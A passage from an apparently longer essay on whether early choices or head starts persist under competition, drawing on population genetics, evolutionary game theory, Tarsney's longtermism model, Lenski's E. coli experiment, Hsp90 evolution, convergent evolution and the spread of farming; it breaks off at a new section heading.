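A type with 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99, and at 99% it has odds of 99 to 1, so its odds must grow 9,801-fold to get from one to the other. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so with a 1% advantage this takes about 919 generations. A type that starts at 10% needs its odds to grow only 891-fold, which takes about 679 generations. Starting with ten times the share therefore shortens the time by about 240 generations but doesn't change which type prevails.

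The effect of a head start grows before it shrinks. The two populations begin 9 percentage points apart. After 340 generations, the favoured type makes up 77% of one population and 23% of the other, a gap of 54 points. The gap is back to 9 points after 679 generations and below one point after 919. If selection stopped at generation 340, the lasting gap would be six times the initial one. The gap shrinks at a steady rate only once the favoured type is common in both populations, when it halves about every 69 generations.

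How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. With daily feedings, 919 generations take two and a half years, but with human generations of 25 years, they take about 23,000 years. Over a single century, a 1% advantage per generation would raise a human group's share from 10% to only about 10.4%.

### When chance can overrule selection

A head start in a neutral trait keeps its full expected effect. If a population stays the same size and each member has one parent, everyone alive will eventually descend from a single present-day member. When no trait affects fitness, every member is equally likely to be that ancestor. A neutral trait's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share, if mutation neither adds nor removes it. Takeover is slow, requiring about 1.4N generations on average in the simplest model when a population of N starts evenly split between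 two types.

In 1962 the population geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula that covers the cases between a neutral trait and an overwhelming advantage. For a population of N members with one parent each, and a type with starting share p and advantage s, it is

chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

As s approaches zero, the chance approaches p. With an advantage of 1%, the formula gives these results:

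| Population | Chance from a 1% share | Chance from a 10% share | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 21% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 86% | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 86% | nearly 100% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

Population size matters because random gains and losses average out among many members, while the effect of selection stays the same. In a large population, the chance that a type with a given advantage, s, takes over depends almost entirely on its number of carriers, n, and is about 1 − e^(−2sn). A type with a 1% advantage takes over about 2% of the time if it starts with one carrier, 63% with 50, and 95% with 150. Help is therefore most likely to affect whether such a type prevails while it is rare. After the first few hundred carriers, extra help changes only how soon the type takes over.

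Some competitions have very few competitors. Suppose 200 states compete, and one kind of constitution gives them a 1% advantage. If 10% of states start with it, the formula gives it a 34% chance of taking over, and if 20% do, a 56% chance. The formula may understate the role of chance, because it includes only the drift from random copying, while plagues, bad harvests and disputed successions also create and destroy states. But states can also deliberately copy a constitution that works, which would strengthen selection.

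### Waiting for enough people to err

When competition has several end states, as in the coordination game between two trading conventions, the starting point may not matter for ever if random shocks keep coming. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young pointed out that the usual concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy misses the long-run effect of these shocks. They proposed a different test, now called stochastic stability. Roughly, a state passes if the population still spends a substantial part of its time there as the shocks become extremely rare.

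In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a finite population in which mutations never stop, and found that these mutations drastically reduce the number of long-run equilibria. H. Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year.

Suppose traders follow one of two conventions, A or B, and A is the better choice when more than 40% of them follow it. Each trader normally chooses the better convention given what the others did last time, but has a small chance of choosing the other by mistake. A population that follows B will switch to A only if more than 40% of traders err at once, while a switch from A to B requires more than 60% to err at once. With ten traders who each err 1% of the time, the population stays with B for about 40 million periods on average, and with A for about 860 billion. Over the very long run, it follows A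 about 99.995% of the time, whichever convention it started with.

Errors favour the convention that earns more when half the population follows each, which game theorists call risk-dominant. That convention may earn less than the other when everyone follows it. If B earned 2 against everyone, traders would still be richer if they all followed A, but A would earn more than B only when more than two-thirds of them followed it, so errors would favour B.

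With 100 traders instead of ten, the average time to escape from B rises from 40 million periods to about 10^54 periods. Even if a period lasted one second, that would be about 3 × 10^46 years, and the last stars will probably burn out within about 10^14 years. So a larger population preserves the starting point when individuals do better by matching the majority, although it makes the starting point matter less when one type has a fixed advantage.

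Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four time spans to keep such results apart. In the short run a population barely moves from where it began, and in the medium run it starts to respond to selection. In the long run it may reach an equilibrium, but the starting point determines which one. History stops mattering only in the "ultralong run", after random shocks have repeatedly moved the population from one equilibrium to another. A theorem about the ultralong run does little to support the strong claim if that run begins only after all the stars have burned out.

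### Why the wait may be much shorter

The figure of 10^54 assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines the outcome in large populations of this kind, but that evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with only a few neighbours.

Suppose the 100 traders stand in a circle and each trades only with the two beside her. If two neighbouring Bs switch to A by mistake, each now has one neighbour who follows A, so both stick with A because it earns them 1.5 on average, while B would earn them 1. The traders on either side of the pair face the same choice and switch too, so A spreads by one trader in each direction every period. With an error rate of 1%, some neighbouring pair will err together about once in 100 periods. All 100 traders can therefore switch to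 A in about 150 periods, and the first pair would not take longer to appear in a bigger circle. If two neighbours in a circle of As switched to B by mistake, they would switch back, because one neighbour who follows A is enough to make A the better choice.

Many networks lie between these extremes. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, found that a better convention spreads slowly through well-connected networks, such as random ones, and fast through poorly connected ones where links mostly join neighbors, as on a map. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability*, showed that change also comes faster when a population can move through intermediate steady states instead of making one large jump. A village custom may therefore be much easier to displace than a global standard, even if their origins were equally accidental.

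How long the starting point matters also depends on how people learn. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, an agent occasionally compares her recent earnings, which depend partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration. If they fall short, she drops her strategy and usually copies a randomly chosen member of the population. These "muddlers" sometimes abandon a good strategy after bad luck. A single mutation is enough to introduce the rival strategy, and muddling can then spread it through the rest of the population.

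Binmore and Samuelson compared the two kinds of learning in a game with 100 agents and a mutation rate of one in a thousand, where an agent should switch once 33 of the others have. If agents always choose the best reply except when they mutate, the expected wait for the population to switch is about 1.7 × 10^72 periods. If they muddle, it is about 300,000 periods. When mutations are very rare, halving their rate roughly doubles the wait with muddling but makes the wait with best replies more than eight billion times longer.

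Muddlers may also end up at a different equilibrium from best-repliers. Best-repliers escape an equilibrium by leaving its basin in a single jump, so their chance of escape depends only on the basin's width. Muddlers have to cross the basin step by step against selection, so their chance also depends on how strongly selection pulls them back. They may therefore settle on the convention that gives everyone a higher payoff even when the other is risk-dominant.

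This sensitivity makes the ultralong run hard to predict. Juang and Sabourian (2021), in *Rules and Mutation*, cite a proof by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that if error rates can vary arbitrarily between states, every long-run outcome of the error-free process can be made stochastically stable. Juang and Sabourian assume that people who are doing badly experiment more. If people can also choose among a rich enough set of rules for playing the game, the outcomes that survive are those that give the worst-off player as much as possible. But if people experiment equally often however well they are doing, any outcome can survive. So a society's starting convention may fade while its habits of experiment determine what replaces it, and those habits may also be open to influence.

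All these waiting times assume that people make mistakes independently of one another. But a war or a currency collapse can push millions of people off a convention in the same month. Such shocks could end a convention long before independent mistakes would, so the astronomical figures are a poor guide to how long real institutions will survive.

### What the present reveals about the past

In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2014), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel asked how much we can learn about a population's past from its present state. They measured this by mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is symmetrical, so if the present state gives no information about the starting state, knowing the starting state would not have helped anyone predict the present.

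Sober and Steel consider processes in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. In any such process, the information that the present provides about the past can never increase with time. If a finite population can get from every state to every other, and doesn't move through them in a fixed cycle, that information eventually falls to zero. This is why mutation erases information about the past even when selection doesn't. Without mutation, a population can get stuck with one type, and some information may then last forever.

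Sober and Steel show that some evolutionary processes destroy information faster than others. A simple case illustrates this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether 100 or 900 members of a population of 1,000 carry a trait at the start, and an observer who returns after one type has taken over has to guess how the coin landed:

- If the trait is neutral, she can guess right 90% of the time, because the more common type usually wins.
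- If the trait has a 1% advantage, it nearly always wins from 900 carriers and wins 86% of the time from 100, so her best guess is right only about 57% of the time.
- If selection strongly favours whichever type is more common, she will almost always be right.

Sober and Steel connect their results with Darwin's principle that useful similarities are poor evidence of common ancestry, and that useless or harmful ones are better. Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined because streamlining helps animals swim fast, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to have a lasting influence on the future should look for traits that selection ignores, or traits that succeed because others already share them.

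When a lineage branches, several separate descendants can together reveal more about an ancestor than one can. Suppose a population in which 60% carry a neutral trait founds 1,000 isolated colonies with the same mix. In each colony, eventually either everyone will have the trait or no one will, but about 600 colonies will keep it. An early change has the same expected effect as in a single population, but its actual effect is much more predictable.

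### Effects that one event can cancel

Over millions of years, conquests, catastrophes and rediscoveries could interrupt any of these processes. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, treats such interruptions as events that nullify the effect of an action. Suppose an action makes it more likely that the world will be in some good state 1,000 years from now. A negative event later destroys that state, while a positive event brings it about even if the action failed or never took place. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether anyone acted. Positive events correspond to the reasoning behind the strong claim, that what competition favours would have arisen anyway.

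If nullifying events come at a constant rate of r per year, an effect has a probability of e^(−rt) of surviving for t years. The expected value of the action is then

EV = p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the amount by which the action raises the probability of the good state, and v(t) is how much better the good state is per year. The integral runs from the start of the far future until the universe, or the Earth, can no longer support intelligent life. If v is constant and that end is a long way off, the result is close to p × v / r, as if the effect lasted for exactly 1/r years.

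Tarsney's main example is a grant of $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction. He deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. The grant raises the probability of survival by only 2 × 10^−14, and if humanity survives it stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year. With one nullifying event per million years on average, the grant is worth

2 × 10^−14 × 6 × 10^9 × 10^6 = 120 years of healthy life

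The same money spent on the best public health programmes would yield about 10,000. The grant would do better only if r were below about 0.000000012 a year, or one event in 83 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that.

The result changes if humanity's descendants settle other stars, because the value at stake then grows roughly with the cube of time. The grant then does better as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. An advantage of 1% per human generation eventually makes the effect of a head start fade at about 0.0004 a year, three times that threshold. Even weak selection could therefore matter, although the threshold would be higher with a less pessimistic value of p.

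Tarsney doesn't think anyone should rely on a single guess at r. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is a millionth or less. That alone makes the grant worth about 47 times as much as the public health programmes. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds if people should maximise expected value. But it may then depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he shares the worry that this takes expected value reasoning too far. He also sees some reason to care about the next thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

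The model leads him to favour preventing extinction over reforming institutions or values, because later generations could more easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we failed. That seems plausible for most reforms, but less so for conventions that everyone has reason to keep as long as others do. In a large, well-connected population, such conventions might last until something disturbs everyone at once.

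### What a constant rate leaves out

A constant rate implies that an effect is as likely to disappear in its millionth year, if it lasts that long, as in its first. Many people expect the danger of catastrophe to fall, especially once humanity has spread beyond one planet. Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism. He also notes that most of today's worst risks were unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may replace those that fade.

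Even if the true rate is constant, uncertainty about it makes the expected rate fall over time. Suppose r is equally likely to be one in a hundred or one in a million per year. An effect then has about a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, because it will almost certainly last that long at the lower rate. Averaging the two rates first would give a chance of only 0.7%. If the effect lasts 1,000 years, the lower rate is almost certainly the true one, so the effect will probably last much longer.

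The model also assumes that each nullifying event erases every effect of the starting point, although a conquest may destroy a country's laws and leave its religion intact. A constant rate cannot by itself describe a head start that grows from 9 points to 54 before it fades.

Finally, Tarsney assumes that the choice of action doesn't affect when nullifying events occur. But some actions, such as making a constitution hard to amend or keeping copies of a library on several continents, are meant to delay these events. In the Earth-bound model, halving r, the rate of nullifying events, roughly doubles the value of a lasting improvement, unless r is already so low that the improvement would probably last until Earth becomes uninhabitable anyway. If humanity is spreading through space, the value can rise almost with the fourth power of 1/r, so halving r could multiply it by up to sixteen.

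## What biological evolution shows about repeatability

In theory, competition can have one possible outcome or several, but we can't tell from theory which is more common. Life on Earth offers some evidence because it is the longest competition anyone can study, and biologists have argued for decades about whether it would turn out the same way twice.

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined returning life to a distant point in its past and letting it evolve again. He thought the result would look nothing like the world we know, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve even in a million attempts. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same 500-million-year-old fossils that inspired Gould's book, replied that natural selection repeatedly produces the same few solutions. In his words, "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations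 are limited".

If Conway Morris is right, something like the strong claim holds for living things. An early event may decide which lineage produces big predators, or when, but they will evolve either way. Gould's view, in its purest form, is no more encouraging to anyone who wants to shape the future. If every small change sends history in an unforeseeable direction, early actions fail MacAskill's test of predictability. A planner needs something in between, where the possible outcomes are few enough to recognise and an early difference reliably favours one of them.

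Gould also used the word "contingency" in two senses. Sometimes he imagined restarting evolution from exactly the same conditions, so that only chance could change the outcome. Elsewhere he imagined altering a small detail at the start. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews experiments of both kinds. Experiments that repeat the same starting conditions show whether more than one outcome is possible, and those that vary the starting point show whether it affects which one occurs.

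### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the year before Gould published his lament that nobody could run his experiment, the biologist Richard Lenski started a small version of it. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, identical except for a neutral marker that distinguishes six of them from the other six. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, over six to seven generations, before the glucose runs out. They reproduce without sex and the populations never mix, so any other difference between the populations must come from new mutations, drift and selection. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, which it can later revive. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations, which for humans would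 take more than 1.5 million years.

The twelve populations have evolved alike in many ways. All became much fitter than their ancestor, grew faster and developed larger cells. Ten evolved more tightly coiled DNA. At least three genes acquired mutations in every population, even though most genes did not change in any. But populations with mutations in the same gene rarely had the same change to its DNA letters.

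The populations also diverged. Half evolved much higher mutation rates, and many split into two or more coexisting lineages. Small differences in fitness have persisted, which suggests that the populations are climbing different peaks of the fitness landscape. Daily selection on glucose made them grow similarly well on it, but they differ far more on other foods, such as maltose or lactose. Those differences would matter if the food changed.

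### A discovery that took 31,000 generations

The liquid has always contained a second possible food, citrate, which is far more plentiful in it than glucose. *E. coli* normally can't bring citrate into the cell when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to eat it, even though each had produced billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million letters, so that almost every single-letter change must have occurred many times.

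One of the twelve populations then evolved the ability to use citrate. Citrate users made up about 0.5% of that population at generation 31,500, and 15% and 19% in the next two samples, but only about 1% at generation 33,000. The early ones used citrate very poorly, and a lineage that was better at using glucose had probably almost eliminated them. Further mutations then improved their use of citrate, and the population grew to several times its former size. By generation 65,000, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

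There were two possible explanations. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation, equally likely at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations to prepare the way. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes three experiments:

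- They restarted 72 populations under the original conditions and ran them for about 3,700 generations. Four evolved citrate use, all from founders that dated from generation 30,500 or later.
- They spread bacteria on 340 plates where citrate was the only food, and waited 59 days. Five plates produced citrate users, all from founders of generation 32,000 or 32,500.
- They did the same with 2,800 cultures, containing about 40 trillion cells, for 45 days. Eight produced citrate users, from founders of generation 20,000 or later.

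None of the 852 replays that began before generation 20,000 succeeded. If the starting generation made no difference, the chance of successes favouring later founders as strongly as they did in the three experiments would be less than 1 in 10,000. So at least one enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. How much it helped is less certain, because when Blount measured mutation rates separately, only two of 280 cultures of the promising strains produced citrate users. He concluded that the enabling mutations had raised the rate at least twofold and probably much more. The final step was still several hundred times rarer than a typical single-letter mutation.

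The final step was a duplication that put an unused gene for importing citrate under the control of a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. They found that the ability would already have been slightly useful in the ancestor. But mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much more beneficial at that stage that any rare citrate user would have lost out to them, and those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, when large improvements on glucose were no longer sweeping through the population.

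The other eleven populations might still evolve the ability to eat citrate, in which case earlier accidents would have affected only when it evolved. One success in roughly 750,000 generations, counting all twelve populations, suggests an average wait of about 300 years per population at the laboratory's pace, although a single event is a poor basis for a rate. Blount and colleagues also note that other researchers have obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* through prolonged and intense selection for that ability. The experiment therefore shows only that a valuable innovation can depend on earlier accidents under one set of conditions.

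In another of the twelve populations, two lineages competed early on, and the one that was less fit at the time eventually won. Researchers restarted evolution from early samples and found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce new mutations of large benefit, because of how two of their existing mutations interacted. A forecast based on early fitness would have picked the wrong lineage, for the same reason that a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its descendants' success in Harris's model.

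### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues measured these influences separately. They took one clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose. They measured adaptation as the change in the average of all 36 populations, chance as the differences among populations with the same founder, and history as the differences between groups with different founders.

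Suppose one trio ends with fitnesses of 1.29, 1.30 and 1.31, and another with 1.39, 1.40 and 1.41. Chance then accounts for the small spread within each trio, and history accounts for most of the gap between the two trios.

At first, the founders differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, because they had not previously been selected for it. After 1,000 generations, adaptation had largely erased these differences, and their descendants had nearly the same fitness. Cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, was still influenced much more by history and chance. This fits the earlier result that a head start lasts longest in traits that are not under selection.

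Later experiments gave mixed results. Among 230 yeast strains bred from two very different parents, adaptation again erased most of the effects of history. But two closely related viruses still differed in how much they could improve after earlier evolution had left them in different parts of the fitness landscape, and *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to glucose at different rates. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to erase the effects of history the longer populations have been apart and the more their environments have differed. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that history also affects how far *E. coli* can diversify.

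An early event can be necessary for a later one without making the outcome uncertain. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in *E. coli* that had run out of food for long periods. In the study, a mutation is contingent if its benefit depends heavily on earlier adaptive mutations. If nearly every population acquires the earlier mutation, nearly every population can also benefit from the later one. This dependence makes populations diverge only if it is uncertain whether each will acquire the earlier mutation.

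An outcome can also depend on history without depending on it predictably. One experimental paper reports this finding in its title, *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history but only shallow history creates predictable patterns*. If the finding holds more widely, people may be able to forecast the effects of recent differences between competitors but not of ancient ones, even where both matter.

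### Proteins that can't go back

A protein can also keep the same function through a billion years of evolution while its parts become almost impossible to replace. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold, and yeast can't live without it. Versions from animals and other distant relatives still work in yeast, so its basic function has hardly changed. Starr, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution*, investigated whether the changes in its sequence could have happened in any order, and whether evolution could still undo them.

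Researchers compared one protein across 261 species to infer its ancestral forms, back to the common ancestor of fungi, animals and amoebas. A protein is a chain of building blocks called amino acids. In the section they studied, 72 of the 221 positions in the chain had changed on the way to modern baker's yeast. Those positions had once held 98 amino acids that yeast no longer has there.

The researchers put each of the 98 old amino acids into the modern protein, one at a time, and let the resulting yeast strains compete. They estimate that 93% of the old amino acids reduced fitness, typically by about 1% per generation, though other statistical methods gave figures between 54% and 95%. They then put modern amino acids into the reconstructed ancestor and found that about half were harmful, with a margin of error from 27% to 96%.

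The old amino acids do harm in the modern protein because they work badly with the new ones, not because the modern protein is better. A version from about 450 million years ago differs from the modern one at 42 positions in this section. If the old amino acids did as much harm together as they do separately, yeast with the whole ancient section would have only 65% of normal fitness, but it had 99%. About 83% of the amino acids that came and went depended on earlier changes, became hard to replace because of later ones, or both. The QWERTY keyboard also became hard to replace once typists had trained on it, although no step in Hsp90's history needed anyone to expect the next.

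To make these effects large enough to measure, Starr and colleagues used yeast that produces only about 1% of the normal amount of Hsp90. They estimate that the typical disadvantage of 1% would shrink to about five in a million at normal Hsp90 levels. Drift would outweigh such a slight difference in a small population, but probably not in the very large populations typical of microbes.

In 2022 Yeonwoo Park, Brian Metzger and Joseph Thornton examined how long such predictions stay valid. They took ancient and modern versions of another protein section, which binds to DNA, spanning 700 million years of evolution, and measured the effect of every possible single amino acid change in each. For most changes, the effect in an early version gradually stopped predicting the effect in later ones. The effects changed at a fairly steady rate and in no particular direction. A biologist could therefore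 estimate how quickly a prediction would go out of date, but not which mutations would be useful by then.

Evolution could also have produced different protein sequences. Starr and Thornton had earlier tested a huge collection of variants of a protein that gained a new function some 500 million years ago. Lab Manager's *Scientists Create Alternate Evolutionary Histories in Test Tube* says they found a "myriad of other ways" it could have turned out. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reports that when researchers evolved proteins from another family towards the same function in the laboratory, distantly related starting points led to almost entirely different mutations. These results show strong path dependence to someone who cares what a protein is made of, but little to someone who cares only whether it works.

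### Lizards, woodpeckers and the aye-aye

Laboratory experiments last decades at most, but similar environments on different islands or continents provide rough replays of evolution that last millions of years. The biologist Jonathan Losos has studied one of the best examples, the anole lizards of the Caribbean. On the four largest islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, most of the more than one hundred species belong to six types that live in different parts of the vegetation. For example, lizards that hunt on the ground near tree trunks have long legs for running and jumping, while those that creep along twigs have short ones. Cuba and Hispaniola have all six types, Puerto Rico has five and Jamaica four. Lizards of the same type look alike across islands but are usually more closely related to the other types on their own island, which shows that the same types evolved separately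 several times.

Even here evolution did not repeat itself fully, since two islands lack at least one type and some species have no counterpart elsewhere. The lizards also began with very similar bodies and genes, and distant relatives converge less reliably. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a Madagascan lemur, both feed on grubs inside dead wood. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and extracts the grub with a long tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and uses a long, thin finger. Their methods differ because birds have no teeth or fingers to adapt and primates have no beak.

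Conway Morris finds convergence among much more distant relatives. In *Evolution* (2010), he notes that bacteria and archaea, two of the oldest branches of life, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming and similar ways of living in extreme heat and salt. He suggests that such cases may help predict what microbes on other planets are like.

But we can learn little about how often convergence happens from a list of cases where it did. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, and nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions without evolving them. Blount and colleagues point out that one could compile an equally impressive list of animals that evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the human lineage. They also offer New Zealand as a test of the idea that Earth-like planets would have Earth-like life. It had no native land mammals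 except bats, one of which took to foraging on the ground. Its other inhabitants included flightless parrots, giant eagles and moas, huge birds that browsed on plants as deer do elsewhere. Animals there filled many of the usual ecological roles, but they were clearly different from the animals of Europe.

### A code that may have frozen early

Almost all life uses the same genetic code, the table by which cells translate DNA into proteins. It assigns each of the 64 three-letter DNA sequences to one of twenty amino acids or to a stop signal. In 1968 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, suggested that the table might be a "frozen accident". It could have arisen partly by chance, but once organisms had many proteins, reassigning a sequence would have altered thousands of them at once and almost certainly killed the cell.

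The code is too good at limiting the damage from errors to be a pure accident, however. Misreading one letter of a word often gives the same amino acid, or one with similar properties. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the natural code with a million random alternatives, made by shuffling the amino acids among the existing groups of words. By their measure, only one limited the damage better.

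That sounds like a victory for selection, but there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 ways to shuffle twenty amino acids, or about 2.4 × 10^18. If one in a million is better than the natural code, there are still more than two trillion better ones. Selection could have eliminated 99.9999% of the possibilities and left accident to choose among the rest. (The good design may not even be due to selection for resisting errors. If early life added new amino acids by giving similar ones neighbouring words, some of that resistance would have come free.)

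The genetic code is not completely frozen either. Mitochondria, the energy-producing structures in our cells, use a slightly different version, as do some microbes. These versions change only a few of the code's words, and mitochondria make very few proteins of their own, so a change does them less harm. People who want to influence a standard of this kind have a better chance while little depends on it.

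### Who was there first

Mammals and dinosaurs shared the land for about 150 million years, during which few mammals grew bigger than a badger. Then, 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck and every dinosaur lineage except the birds died out. Within a million years, some mammals were heavier than any before them, and later several groups on different continents independently evolved species weighing tonnes.

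Incumbency would explain this pattern. Small mammals couldn't become large in a single step, and the intermediate stages would have competed poorly with dinosaurs that had been large for millions of years. A population of dinosaurs and small mammals could therefore resist invasion by large mammals, even if large mammals would have done equally well once fully developed. The asteroid removed the incumbents, so mammals only had to be better than dinosaurs at surviving the disaster, not at being large.

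Climate or mammals' own biology may also have helped keep them small, and nobody can rerun the period without dinosaurs. American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* observes that evolution takes place within the wider history of the Earth, including asteroid strikes. Conway Morris has argued that the impact only hastened a rise of mammals that would have happened anyway. If he is right, a later change in climate might have opened the way for mammals as the asteroid did. But mammals remained secondary to dinosaurs for 150 million years, which suggests that an early occupant can keep a role for as long as nothing removes it.

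### From performance to lineage

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found that populations tend to resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in the traits behind it, and least in their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a virus experiment that fits this order, in which evolutionary history affected the viruses' genes but not their traits. In some exceptions, the same genes changed but populations developed different traits.

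Part of the pattern is unsurprising. Fitness combines the effects of all an organism's traits, as The LTEE, the website of Lenski's experiment, notes, so many different combinations can add up to the same total. Evidence about lineages comes mostly from nature, where it is weaker because there are so few independent cases. Taken together, the evidence supports roughly this:

| Level | How far it repeats | When early events matter most |
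|---|---|---|
| Performance | Usually converges if populations face the same test for long enough | When improvement needs a rare series of steps |
| Form | Often repeats among close relatives, less often among distant ones | When ancestors have different parts to adapt |
| Mechanism | Repeats in outline, seldom in detail | At most times, because later changes build on earlier ones |
| Lineage | Depends heavily on who is already there and who survives disasters | Before anyone fills a role, and just after a catastrophe |

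The implications for the far future depend on where values belong in the table, which we can't determine from biology. If values strongly affect how well agents compete, they resemble growth on glucose, and selection will tend to make them alike. If many different values can lead to the same competitive behaviour, as Christiano supposes, they are more like the amino acids of Hsp90, and the starting point could matter for a very long time.

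### Where foresight and exact copying change the result

Natural selection can't favour a mutation for what it will make possible later, so the enabling mutations for citrate use had to spread by luck or because they were useful for something else. An engineer who wanted bacteria to eat citrate would give them a working gene for importing it. Some wild *E. coli* have acquired such a gene on rings of DNA that probably came from other species. Lenski's populations couldn't plan or acquire genes this way. Agents that can plan and copy methods from others should converge on good methods much more reliably than his bacteria did, so an advantage like the citrate users' would rarely stay with one competitor for long.

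But a borrowed part may do harm in a new design even if it worked well in the old one, as Hsp90 shows, and the same may be true of a law or a piece of software. Foresight can also strengthen incumbents. Unlike the dinosaurs, which could not foresee that mammals might replace them, a dominant company or state can identify a future rival while it is still small and buy, ban or destroy it.

Much of the unpredictability in proteins comes from mutation, which exact copying removes. A forecast about a design that never mutates therefore needn't become unreliable over time in the same way. Copies also make it possible to restore earlier versions. Evolution can rarely restore old amino acids one at a time, because each step is harmful, but yeast with the complete 450-million-year-old section of Hsp90 did almost as well as modern yeast. A civilisation that kept full records of its earlier institutions,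 or full copies of earlier minds, could try to restore one in full, as Lenski's laboratory revives its frozen bacteria. It would still have to fit the restored version into a changed world.

Blount and colleagues remark that natural selection has no clear analogue in human history, in which case human affairs should be less repeatable than evolution. The remark may be too strong, since firms and states do compete, and some of their methods spread because they work. But firms and states don't pass on their traits reliably, and there are very few of them. The world has about two hundred states, while each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria by the end of the day, enough to test most simple mutations many times.

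## What human history shows about choices under competition

The spread of farming is the best historical evidence for the strong claim. Twelve thousand years ago almost everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, and today almost nobody does. Farming took over largely through competition and reached nearly every place where crops will grow, even though it seems to have made life worse for many who lived through the change.

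### The spread of farming

Assadi uses farming as his main example of competition overriding choice. A given piece of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Even if most people had wanted to prevent this, they could not have coordinated across a continent with Stone Age technology.

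They might well have wanted to, because early farmers ate worse and suffered more disease. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the skeletal heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to the hunter-gatherers before them, early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than expected, a sign of hunger or illness in childhood. Europeans had regained most of that height by the Iron Age, some 5,000 years later. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

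Assadi is more cautious in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. He points out that early farmers left no memoirs, so we can only infer what they wanted. He also concedes that farming may have been the better life.

Farming can spread because farmers replace their neighbours or because the neighbours copy them, and ancient DNA shows that both happened. In Turkey and Iran, which were among the places where farming began, the earliest farmers descended largely from local hunter-gatherers who had changed how they lived. Across much of Europe, farmers displaced the hunter-gatherers. Europe's first farmers descended mostly from people who had farmed in what is now Turkey, and at first had little ancestry from European hunter-gatherers.

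In the 1970s Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled the European expansion as a wave that moves at a speed of

v = 2 × √(r × D)

where r is the growth rate of the farming population at the front and D measures how far families move, in square kilometres per year. If r is 2% a year and D is 12.5, the front advances one kilometre a year, roughly the average pace that archaeologists find in Europe. If hunter-gatherers had somehow halved the farmers' growth rate, the front would still have advanced at 0.7 kilometres a year. A place 1,000 kilometres away would have had about four more centuries without farms. That is a long time to the people living there, but it changes only the date.

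The strong claim, that competition erases the effects of early choices, fits the practice of farming much better than it fits the farmers. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it would probably have reached Europe whatever any one group did. But the first farmers to arrive came from what is now Turkey, and their origin mattered a great deal to Europe's later ancestry and probably to its languages and customs.

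### What Japan gave up

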